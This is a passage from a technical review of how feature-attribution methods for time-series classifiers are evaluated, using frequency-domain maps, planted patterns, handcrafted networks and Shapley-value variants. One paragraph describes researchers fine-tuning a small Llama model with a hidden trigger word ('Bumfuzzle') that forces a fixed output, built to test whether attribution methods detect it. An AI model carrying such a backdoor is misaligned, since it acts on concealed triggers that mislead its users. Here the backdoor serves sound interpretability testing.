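In the example, the time gradient is a 5-cycle wave, so the sum is $2a_5$ for $k=5$ and zero for every other frequency. Gradient times input therefore assigns $2(a_5^2 + b_5^2) = 2$ to frequency 5 and zero to the rest. Integrated gradients halves this to 1, which is the whole output.

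*Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) applies the construction to any invertible transform and to existing attribution methods. Besides frequency, it uses a time-frequency space, the differences between neighbouring samples, the signal shifted so that its minimum is zero, and a decomposition into trend and cycles. The earlier *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) adds the transform as an extra layer and carries the time-step scores back through it.

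Software usually stores each Fourier component as one complex number, which ordinary integrated gradients does not accept. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, derive a version that does:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(z) = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{Re}\left[\frac{\partial (f\circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_k}\,(z_k - z'_k)\right] d\alpha,$$

where $z'$ is the transformed baseline and the derivative is taken along the straight path from $z'$ to $z$. The scores still satisfy completeness. Because the Fourier transform is linear, a straight path between two spectra corresponds to the straight path between the two recordings. The time map and the frequency map therefore divide up the same total, using the same gradients.

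### Why a pure tone is too easy

Kechris and colleagues illustrate their method with an example much like the one above, in which one class oscillates at about 1 Hz and the other at about 4 Hz. They built the classifier by hand, with one filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes those above, so they knew exactly how it worked. The time map highlighted points at regular intervals. The frequency map highlighted only the 1 Hz component for the slow signal and only the 4 Hz component for the fast one.

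The frequency map is much easier to read, but its result on a pure tone is almost guaranteed. With an all-zero baseline, components absent from the input get no attribution, so by completeness the one component present gets all of it. The total-power model $h$, which ignores frequency, also passes this test.

Adding a distractor separates the two models. Suppose the recording contains a 5-cycle wave and a 3-cycle wave, both of amplitude 1:

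| Input | Model | Credit to frequency 3 | Credit to frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cycles | $p_5 - p_8$ | 0 | 1 |
| 5 cycles | Total power | 0 | 1 |
| 5 and 3 cycles | $p_5 - p_8$ | 0 | 1 |
| 5 and 3 cycles | Total power | 1 | 1 |

A useful test of frequency explanations thus needs signals with strong components that the model should ignore.

### Learning which frequencies are enough

FLEXtime, introduced by Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, does not distribute credit for the output. It searches for a small set of frequency bands that is enough to preserve the prediction. A bank of $L$ filters splits the recording into bands $h_l * x$, and a mask gives each band a weight $m_l$ between 0 and 1. The network, which stays fixed, then receives

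$$x^M = \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l\,(h_l * x).$$

For each recording, gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise

$$-\log \hat y_c^M\,\hat y_c + \lambda \max\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_l m_l - r,\; 0\right),$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the original probability of the class to explain and $\hat y_c^M$ is its probability after masking. The left-hand term grows when the masked recording loses the prediction. The right-hand term penalises a mask that lets through more than a share $r$ of the bands, typically 5 to 15%. If either of two bands would be enough on its own, the mask can drop one of them, whereas integrated gradients may credit both. A band that is missing from the mask may therefore still matter to the network.

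Masking single Fourier components would be simpler, but cutting them off sharply makes the signal ring. When Brüsch and colleagues isolated the band from 124 to 130 Hz in a recording of the spoken word "one" by setting all other components to zero, oscillations appeared in a stretch where the original had none. A network given such a crudely masked recording may be responding partly to the ringing. Their filters avoided the ringing.

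### Simulations with known frequencies

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) reported in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* that time-domain methods fail systematically when the label depends on a property such as a dominant frequency or a trend. They call these properties latent because they belong to the signal as a whole. A larger follow-up, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), covered ten simulated experiments. In four, the label depended on a short shape in the recording, often planted at a known moment. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of a Fourier series, with two experiments for each parameter. The signals contained either one sine wave or ten, and only the informative parameter was distributed differently in each class.

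The study trained six kinds of network and applied four widely used attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The networks learned the frequency task, with accuracies between 91% and 97%, but the maps were not interpretable. Given the ten humps, this reflects a limit on what a time map can display and does not show that the scores were wrong. In the phase experiments, a standard recurrent network reached only 52% accuracy, close to guessing. It had not learned to use phase, so no explanation of it could have passed.

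The study recommends counterfactual explanations when the maps are unreadable. These show a similar recording from the other class next to the original, which made differences in phase and amplitude visible. The study also recommends extracting the relevant features first and training the network on those.

Brüsch and colleagues tested explanations that were already in the frequency domain. They divided the frequency axis into 32 regions and filled between one and ten of them with activity. The class depended on which of four specific regions were active, which gives 16 classes. They trained a convolutional network on each of five sets of 10,000 signals and tested the explanations on 992 signals per set. The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every informative frequency ranks above every uninformative one. Precision is the share of highlighted frequencies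 that are informative, and recall is the share of informative frequencies that are highlighted. Both columns below summarise many cut-offs.

| Method | Precision-recall area | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqRISE (random masks) | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| FLEXtime | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| FreqMask (masks single components) | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

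The difference between FreqRISE and FLEXtime is not significant. Integrated gradients rarely highlighted a wrong frequency, but it concentrated its credit on so few frequencies that it missed most of the informative ones. All the gradient methods in this test used a transform in front of the model, so the results compare methods within the frequency domain and do not compare the time domain with the frequency domain.

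*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from the tones of a push-button telephone. Each of the 12 keys plays two frequencies at once, one for its row and one for its column, so a network needs both to identify the key. Frehr and colleagues placed the pair in one of ten short time frames and added as many as four other frequencies at random moments, some as loud as the real tones. A correct explanation marks the pair's two points in a grid of 33 frequencies by 10 frames.

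Their own method, XACT, extends FLEXtime's learned masks to cover time and frequency together. On average, 97.0% of its two highest-ranked points were correct, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE and 83.6% for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. The distractors make this much stronger evidence than a test on a pure tone, because a method that just picked the loudest frequencies would often be wrong.

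### Sleep and pulse

Natural recordings have no planted frequencies, but some frequencies can be expected from physiology. Brüsch and colleagues averaged the explanations of a network that sorts brain recordings into sleep stages. For the stage called N2, the explanations from both FLEXtime and integrated gradients peaked near 3 and 13 Hz. The 13 Hz peak matches sleep spindles, bursts of 12 to 14 Hz typical of this stage. For deep sleep, both methods peaked around 2 Hz, as expected of slow waves. Wakefulness typically has activity at 8 to 13 Hz, but neither method showed a peak there. Brüsch and colleagues suggest that the electrodes, at the front of the head, were poorly placed to record it. That is plausible, but the missing peak could equally mean that the network did not use this activity or that both methods overlooked it.

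Pulse is the clearest case of a known period. Kechris and colleagues examined KID-PPG, a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. In a recording where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the frequency map highlighted the true heart rate and twice that rate, a normal overtone of the pulse. In another, where the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. This suggests that the network had relied on interference such as arm movement, and that the mismatch with the known regularity came from the model rather than the explanation.

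They also removed the features with the highest scores. Deleting the top 3% of Fourier components changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by 10.13. Part of this gap arises because a pulse signal has most of its power in a few frequencies, so 3% of the components can carry far more of that power than 3% of the time points.

RhythmFormer is a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour in a video of their face. Its attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the video draws on the others, keeps only the 40 highest-scoring regions at each step. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) checks whether explanations highlight skin, the only part of the picture that carries a pulse, and whether the highlighted areas affect the output. It does not check whether explanations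 show the period of the pulse.

Skin coverage is the share of a heat map's total that falls on the face and neck. For the other check, Chen and Nordling divided the picture's pixels into eight groups by their importance in the map, replaced each group in turn with its average colour, and measured the change in the predicted pulse wave. The score is 1 if more important groups always cause larger changes, and −1 if the order is reversed. They used 141 clips, each just over five seconds long, from 12 people.

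| Method | Median skin coverage | Median faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Attention rollout | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Attention flow | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Beyond Intuition | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Rollout multiplies the attention of successive layers to trace how information travels. This restored every connection that RhythmFormer had set to zero in some layer, and these connections made up about 48% of the total weight between different regions. Beyond Intuition reduces the weight of the restored connections by accounting for how much information each connection carries and how sensitive the output is to it.

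On its own, skin coverage measures plausibility, because a face detector with no access to the network would score a perfect 1. The replacement test does involve the network. Beyond Intuition scored −0.53 on one clip, in which the person rubbed an eye for six of the 160 frames. When Chen and Nordling replaced those frames with neighbouring ones, the score rose to 0.76. Across clips, the faithfulness score did not correlate significantly with the error in heart rate, so a faithful map does not indicate an accurate estimate. However, RhythmFormer made almost no errors on this dataset, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

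### Does the choice of domain decide the answer?

Rezaei and Liu assume that a sparser explanation, one with fewer highlighted features, is easier to understand and more likely to reveal the nature of the data. They propose computing explanations in several spaces and automatically selecting the best by a measure such as sparsity. However, a researcher who expects a rhythm might choose the frequency domain, get a single sharp peak, and take it as confirmation that the network uses the rhythm. The total-power model yields the same peak, because the signal is simple in that domain whatever the network does. Similarly, a single click occupies one point in time but spreads over all frequencies. Kechris and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen domain can produce clean-looking but misleading maps.

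The best reply is to count an explanation's simplicity in its favour only after it has passed a test on the network. Rezaei and Liu set all features with a non-negligible score to zero and count how often the predicted label changes. They disregard the sparsity of any explanation for which fewer than half the labels change. For example, LIME's explanations of a network that recognises spoken digits were very sparse in the time domain, but removing the features they highlighted changed none of the labels.

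On recordings of engine noise, removing the features that DeepLIFT highlighted changed 52% of one network's labels in the time domain and 97% in the frequency domain. The 52% is weak evidence that the highlighted features mattered, because the task has only two classes and a network that gave every altered recording the same label would also change about half its labels. For a network with another architecture, removing the highlighted features changed no labels in any domain, so moving to the frequency domain does not make a failing method work.

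The results can also contradict the researcher's expectations. Rezaei and Liu expected recordings of hand movements to be simplest as differences between neighbouring samples, but the frequency explanations were sparser. Kechris and colleagues compared their frequency maps with TIMING, a time-domain variant of integrated gradients, by removing the top features and measuring how much the output changed. The frequency maps did better than TIMING on the Wafer dataset (0.772 to 0.674) and worse on the Freezer dataset (0.252 to 0.409).

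Removal tests aren't conclusive, because removing one Fourier component alters every sample, and vice versa. The scores can also be too high. In Frehr and colleagues' experiments on sleep recordings, the network gave the correct sleep stage an average probability of 0.95 when given the components that FreqRISE selected, although its accuracy on complete recordings was only 80%. They therefore also rank components by amplitude alone, as a control that ignores the network.

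A stricter test is to use the explanation to predict the model's output on new signals, because these predictions do not depend on how the map is drawn. If the model in the worked example relies on the difference between frequencies 5 and 8, adding a 3-cycle wave should leave its output at 1, and speeding the signal up from 5 cycles to 8 should change it to −1. The total-power model fails both predictions, because its output rises to 2 when the 3-cycle wave is added and stays at 1 when the signal speeds up.

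## Features planted at known places in time series

The frequencies in the previous examples run through a whole recording. An experimenter can instead plant a feature in one short stretch and note where it is, which gives a map over time a definite target. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, use a typical recipe:

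1. Generate a background $n$, such as 150 samples of Gaussian noise.
2. Add a pattern $f$ that defines the class, such as a burst of a sine wave, to get $x = n + f$. The pattern fills a window at a random position and is zero elsewhere, so its position does not reveal the class.
3. Record the window as a mask, with a 1 for every sample inside it and a 0 for every sample outside.
4. Train a network to predict the class, and check its accuracy on new recordings.
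5. Compute an attribution map for each new recording and measure how well its high scores match the mask.

### Scoring a map

The last step treats the map like a ranked list of search results. Suppose a recording has ten samples, the window covers samples 4 to 6, and the map is (0, 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.5, 0). Each cut-off highlights the samples that score at least that much:

| Cut-off | Highlighted samples | Precision | Recall |
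|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 4, 5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 4, 5, 9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 3/4 | 1 |

Lower cut-offs only add background. Plotting precision against recall and joining the points with straight lines gives a curve with an area $A$ of 0.90 beneath it. A random map gets an area of roughly $p$, the window's share of the recording, which is 0.3 here. Baer and colleagues therefore rescale the area to

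$$A' = \frac{A - p}{1 - p},$$

which is 0.86 in the example. A perfect map scores 1, a random one about 0, and a negative score is worse than random.

The score is based on the assumption that a good map covers the whole window. Suppose the planted pattern is a step up in level, and the network recognises it by the jump between samples 3 and 4. A faithful map might give 0.8 to sample 3, 0.9 to sample 4 and 0 to the rest. Its rescaled score is only 0.43, because sample 3 is outside the window and the map gives 0 to samples 5 and 6, which are inside it.

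### Two early benchmarks

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential benchmark of this kind, with ten datasets of multichannel recordings. The planted feature is a constant shift in part of the recording, and it may be small, move around, or occupy only a few time steps. The usual saliency methods gave unreliable maps for recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers. Ismail and colleagues attribute this mainly to the methods not separating when something important happens from which channel it happens in. Scoring each time step first, then each channel within it, improved the maps substantially.

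Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, raise two objections to this benchmark. A constant shift changes the average of the recording, so a network can detect it without learning how the signal changes over time. The benchmark also assumes that the network uses all of the planted feature and nothing else. Turbé and colleagues built a dataset in which a network has to combine at least two channels and learn how they change. Their main score measures how much the network's confidence falls as noise replaces the samples that a method ranks highest. The score does not use the locations of the informative stretches, although these are still known in advance.

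Noise in the middle of a recording could confuse a network merely by being unfamiliar. Turbé and colleagues therefore trained their networks on recordings in which noise had already replaced a random share of the samples, up to 80%, in blocks of one to seven time steps. These are the scores on the synthetic data, where higher is better:

| Method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
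|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Random order | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Shapley value sampling adds the samples to a reference input in many random orders and averages the change that each one causes. KernelSHAP estimates the same quantity by fitting a linear model. On two of the three networks, it did no better than a random ranking of the samples. Even the better methods were more useful for ranking samples than for measuring their effects, since a sample with a score of 0.1, out of a total of 1, did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction.

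Transformers have the highest scores in this table. But on the benchmark of Ismail and colleagues, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) found that transformers had the worst interpretability of the three architectures it tested. The two studies use different datasets and different scores. Turbé and colleagues measure how the network reacts to noise, and the transformer reacted more strongly than the other networks even when the order was random.

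### When the planted truth and the perturbation test disagree

On real data nobody knows where the informative samples are, so researchers usually have to check explanations by altering the input and watching the output, which is called perturbation. Baer and colleagues tested whether perturbation scores agree with the known locations of planted patterns. They made eight datasets by combining four patterns (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave and a rising trend) with two ways of distinguishing the classes. In half of the datasets, the pattern had amplitude 1 in class 0 and amplitude 2 in class 1, and lasted 60 samples in both. In the other half, it lasted 30 samples in class 0 and 60 in class 1, with amplitude 2 in both.

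For each dataset they trained two convolutional architectures, ResNet and InceptionTime, on 1,000 recordings. Accuracy on 300 new recordings was at least 90%, except for one network at 72%. They then explained the predictions with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which hides parts of the input and measures the effect. Their perturbation score replaces samples one at a time with zeros or noise, once starting from the highest-ranked and once from the lowest-ranked:

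$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q_i^{\text{low}} - q_i^{\text{high}}\right).$$

Here $q_i^{\text{high}}$ is the probability of the predicted class after replacing the map's $i$ highest-ranked samples, $q_i^{\text{low}}$ is the probability of that class after replacing the $i$ lowest-ranked samples, and $m$ is the length of the planted window. The score is positive if the highest-ranked samples affect the network's prediction more than the lowest-ranked ones.

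The two scores mostly favoured opposite classes. Judged by the planted window, the maps were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. Judged by perturbation, they were better for class 0 in six. For sine waves of different amplitude, the average over all methods and both networks was:

| Score | Class 0 (weak wave) | Class 1 (strong wave) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the planted window | 0.22 | 0.53 |
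| Perturbation | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The scores also ranked individual recordings differently, with rank correlations from −0.18 to 0.29 within each dataset and class. A researcher who had only the perturbation score would often choose the map that is worse at finding the planted pattern.

The mask has problems too, so the perturbation score is not necessarily wrong. When the classes differ in length, a recording belongs to class 0 because its pattern stops after 30 samples. The quiet stretch that follows is evidence for class 0, but the mask marks it as background. A map that credits this stretch scores lower, which may partly explain class 0's lower scores. A different problem appears with level shifts. When the shifts differed in length, both networks classified every test recording correctly, yet the maps for class 1 matched the window hardly better than random. Baer and colleagues suggest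 that the methods highlight the points where the level changes, as in the step example above, and acknowledge that networks may legitimately rely on such points.

### Shared software and a hidden shortcut

Researchers have usually written their own code for planting features, which makes results hard to compare. The Python package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) generates the recordings, tracks the masks and computes eight scores. Users can choose backgrounds such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle, add patterns to one or several channels, and share the settings as a short text file. The package does not train networks or produce explanations.

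Some of its scores are simpler than the area under a curve. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution inside the window, which is 0.72 for the ten-sample map above. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the top-ranked samples inside the window, which is 0.67 here because two of the top three are inside. A map passes the pointing game if its highest score falls inside the window, as it does here.

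Baer warns that the generation process can leave unintended differences between the classes, which a network may use instead of the planted pattern. Rescaling could create such a difference. The sine waves with amplitudes of 1 and 2 each fill 60 of 150 samples, in noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the weaker wave raises the variance of the whole recording to about 1.2 and the stronger one to about 1.8. If a program rescales every recording to a variance of 1, the noise outside the window has a standard deviation of about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. A network could then classify most recordings from the background alone, and a faithful map would highlight samples that the mask marks as irrelevant.

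### Perfect accuracy, wrong feature

A planted feature is a known fact about the data, but an attribution method is supposed to describe the network, which can classify accurately without using every planted feature. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a network trained on two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the edge, and the other had a round object in each of these places. The network classified both images correctly. Its accuracy was still 100% when it was shown only the edge objects, but fell to 50%, which is chance, when it was shown only the central objects.

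The network had ignored half of what the designers considered the truth, so a map that highlighted only the edge would have described the network correctly but failed to match the mask. Two training images are too few to show how common this is, but the problem is general. Many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. A network may even use samples that carry no information about the class but help it cancel out noise elsewhere.

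### Leaving the network no alternative

One solution is to make every other feature useless. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* does this with natural photographs. It first keeps each original label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, which limits the expected accuracy from the original content to $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are unrelated to that content. It then alters the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive one. A network that does clearly better than chance must be using the watermark. On 200 test images, the probability of getting 120 or more right by guessing is about 0.3%. The same could be done with heart recordings by tossing a coin for each one and adding a small bump if it lands heads.

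The study trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with images altered by watermarks, blurring, noise, or changes in brightness or hue. Seventy of them exceeded 95% accuracy, so a correct map should have placed nearly all the credit on the region where the alteration could appear. SHAP, the best method, put 69% there on average. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have put about 40% there.

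Attention did worse in a similar test on beer reviews. The experimenters labeled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network's accuracy was above 97%, which it could reach only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

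The study also accounts for networks that use a missing feature as evidence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have it at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. The study therefore counts every place where any class could have been altered as part of the correct region. Applying a similar rule to Baer and colleagues' recordings would extend the short windows to cover the samples where a longer pattern would have continued.

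This method guarantees that the network uses something in the region, but doesn't show which part. The network may rely on only one corner of the watermark. The guarantee also applies only to networks trained on the altered data. The study recommends that before developers explain the network they care about, they check that their chosen explanation method finds a feature that a similar network is certain to use.

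### A network built by hand

Zhang and colleagues remove the remaining uncertainty by designing the network as well as the data. In their main test, the network must identify the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background (red, green and blue values all 20). About half of the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour instead.

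They set every weight by hand. The basic component checks whether a whole number $v$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(v-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-i-1)\big).$$

For $i = 4$, $I_{>i}(v)$ is 0 when $v = 4$ and 1 when $v$ is 5 or more, so the difference $I_{>4}(v) - I_{>5}(v)$ is 1 only when $v$ is exactly 5. A colour detector adds three such checks, for red, green and blue, and subtracts 2, so its output after a ReLU is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities.

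The design determines the correct explanation. Each additional pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's count by one, so all these pixels should get an equal positive score. Pixels of the other three colours should get an equal negative score, because they make the winning colour less probable. Background pixels should get zero.

Trained networks often react unpredictably to inputs unlike their training data. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that switch on for any colour outside the design and feed into the counting layers through random connections. They scored each map with $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and set the pass mark at 0.5.

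Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline (0, 0, 0) and passed with the true background colour (20, 20, 20), although a person can barely tell the two colours apart. With the true background as the baseline, every background pixel equals the baseline and gets a score of zero. With black, each background pixel differs from the baseline by 20, and the path from black to the image passes through colours that activate the random channels, so background pixels received arbitrary positive and negative scores.

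DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME scores whole segments of an image, and whether it passed depended on which program drew them. One failure on a suitable network is enough to show that a method is not faithful for every network of that kind, but a pass proves little about networks that weren't tested.

The same design provides a test of perturbation scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by their match with the true explanation, and again by three common perturbation tests. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the order given by the map, and deletion removes them. Sensitivity-N changes random sets of pixels and compares the effect with the sum of their scores. The rank correlations with the truth were:

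| Test | With random reactions to unseen colours | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Correlations based on eight methods are imprecise, but all three tests agreed better with the truth once the unpredictable reactions were gone. Perturbation scores can therefore be wrong even when the truth about the network is certain, so imperfect masks may not fully explain the disagreement that Baer and colleagues found.

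### Unit tests for explanations

Programmers test software with unit tests, each of which checks one small function. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attribution methods, using small handcrafted networks that each have one behavior a method might explain incorrectly. One test covers features that cancel each other. For instance, a normal temperature may lower a patient's predicted risk, unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

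A simplified network for one such pair is $M(x,c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100c)$, where $c$ is 0 or 1 and $x$ is a small positive number. Setting $c = 1$ cancels $x$ completely, so the output for $x = 3$ is 0. Lee and colleagues define the correct scores by setting $c$ to zero first and then $x$. Setting $c$ to zero raises the output from 0 to 3, so $c$ gets −3. Setting $x$ to zero then lowers it from 3 to 0, so $x$ gets 3.

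| Explanation | Score for $x$ | Score for $c$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by definition | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

Integrated gradients misses the conflict because the ReLU outputs zero along the whole path from the baseline, so the gradient is zero too. In the actual test, with ten pairs of features, its mean squared error was 0.175, compared with 0.055 for Shapley value sampling and 0.470 for KernelSHAP.

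Even complete knowledge of the network does not determine the correct scores. Setting $x$ to zero first leaves the output at 0, and setting $c$ to zero next leaves it there. Both features then get a score of 0, as they do with integrated gradients. Shapley values average the scores from the two orders. Lee and colleagues' choice is sensible for a doctor who wants to see that two strong influences cancelled out, but it comes from the purpose of the explanation, not from the network.

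In other tests, the correct answer is less disputable. One network has inputs that add the same amount to the score of every class. These inputs can't affect the predicted probabilities, so they should get no credit. DeepLIFT gave them a lot of credit, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step at a different point from the one recommended in the original description of DeepLIFT. After they corrected this, the error was zero.

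### Back to trained networks

A handcrafted network may be a poor model of a trained one. One of the networks in AttributionLab has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, which is comparable to a small image classifier, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully resemble a trained network. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on their data to compare with the handcrafted ones. With the trained networks, the error of integrated gradients on the conflict test fell from 0.175 to 0.060, while that of KernelSHAP rose from 0.470 to 0.574. They suggest that integrated gradients improved because training probably spreads a conflict over many neurons, so a single ReLU no longer blocks the whole signal. The trained networks were imperfect, so some of these errors may come from the networks and not from the methods.

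Lee and colleagues' test on language models shows how much the choice of network can affect the results. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to answer with one particular Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". One version kept its general ability, scoring about 51% on a set of mathematics problems. Another was trained more aggressively, which damaged its general ability and reduced its score to 8%. Both versions responded to the trigger every time. Feature ablation, which removes each word in turn, gave the trigger word a score of 1.00 in the damaged version but only 0.08 in the intact one. Testing only the damaged version would have greatly overstated how well feature ablation works on ordinary language models.

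Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid handcrafting by applying their removal method to trained networks. They begin with FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds with a body, beak, eye, feet, tail and wings. The training data include birds with missing parts, so removing a part still produces an input similar to the training data.

They turn each bird into a time series by tracing the outline of its silhouette and recording the distance of each point from the centre, which gives up to 1,251 time steps. To measure the importance of the wings, they erase them from the picture, trace the new outline and compare the classifier's outputs. They score the maps in three ways. Similarity adds up the overlap between the map and the true importance, and is 1 for a perfect match. Separation measures how well the map separates important time steps from unimportant ones, and is 0.5 for guessing. The Kullback–Leibler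 divergence measures how far the map's distribution of importance is from the true one, so lower values are better.

| Method | Similarity | Separation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE (random masks) | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.42 | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.39 | 0.49 | 1.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.50 | 5.32 |

KernelSHAP again did no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it failed because it treated each time step as an independent feature, and perhaps also because they gave it only a small set of reference recordings to save computing time.

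The classifier was mediocre, with an $F_1$ score of 0.63. Its mistakes do not invalidate the comparison, because the truth here is whatever the classifier responds to. They would be a serious flaw in a benchmark that takes the truth from the data, because a network that is often wrong has evidently not learned the intended features. A more serious concern here is that erasing the wings generally changes the length of the bird's outline, which shifts the later parts of the bird to different time steps. Some of the change in output may come from this shift, yet the method attributes all of it to the wings.

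The result also depends on the size of the intervention. In a companion test on tables of numbers, each input takes values in steps of 0.01, and its true importance is defined as the change in output when it drops by one step. The plain gradient scored a similarity of 0.98, against 0.64 for integrated gradients. But a gradient measures almost exactly the effect of such a small step, so this definition of true importance largely determined which method scored higher. If the intervention had set each input to zero, methods that compare the input with a zero baseline would have had the advantage.

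## Two correlated features: should the explanation follow the model or the data?

A model can depend on an input that carries no information about the answer, because that input helps it cancel noise in another input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Suppose one electrode picks up a heartbeat mixed with interference from nearby wiring, and another picks up only the interference. The interference signal contains no information about the heart, but subtracting it from the mixed signal leaves a clean trace of the heartbeat. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should assign any importance to the interference electrode.

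Small numbers make the dispute easier to follow. Let the target $y$ be 1 or −1 and the noise $d$ be −2, 0 or 2, with all six combinations equally likely. The model receives

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting $y$, and $x_1$ alone allows at most 67% accuracy. An $x_1$ value of 3 can only come from $y = 1$, but a value of 1 can come from $y = 1, d = 0$ or from $y = -1, d = 2$. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ every time.

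### Shapley values and two ways of removing a feature

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The players join the team one at a time, each receives the change in winnings that their arrival causes, and the result is averaged over all possible orders. For a model with $M$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \big[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\big],$$

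where $R$ runs over the orders, $S_R$ is the set of features that come before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

A model cannot run with an input missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires filling in the unknown features, those outside $S$. Interventional Shapley values draw them from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features. Observational Shapley values draw them only from cases that match the known features, so $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing these values, calls the two kinds "marginal" and "conditional".

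Take $y = 1$ and $d = 2$, so that $x = (3, 2)$. If only $x_1 = 3$ is known, the interventional version tries $x_2 = -2$, 0 and 2, which gives outputs of 5, 3 and 1, with an average of 3. The observational version keeps only the cases where $x_1$ is 3. There $d$ must be 2, so the output is 1. The same procedure gives the other entries, including those for $y = 1$ and $d = 0$, where $x = (1, 0)$:

| Known features | Interventional, (3, 2) | Observational, (3, 2) | Interventional, (1, 0) | Observational, (1, 0) |
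|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences:

| Input | Version | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | Interventional | ½(3 − 0) + ½(1 + 2) = 3 | ½(−2 − 0) + ½(1 − 3) = −2 |
| (3, 2) | Observational | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
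| (1, 0) | Interventional | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| (1, 0) | Observational | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½ | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½ |

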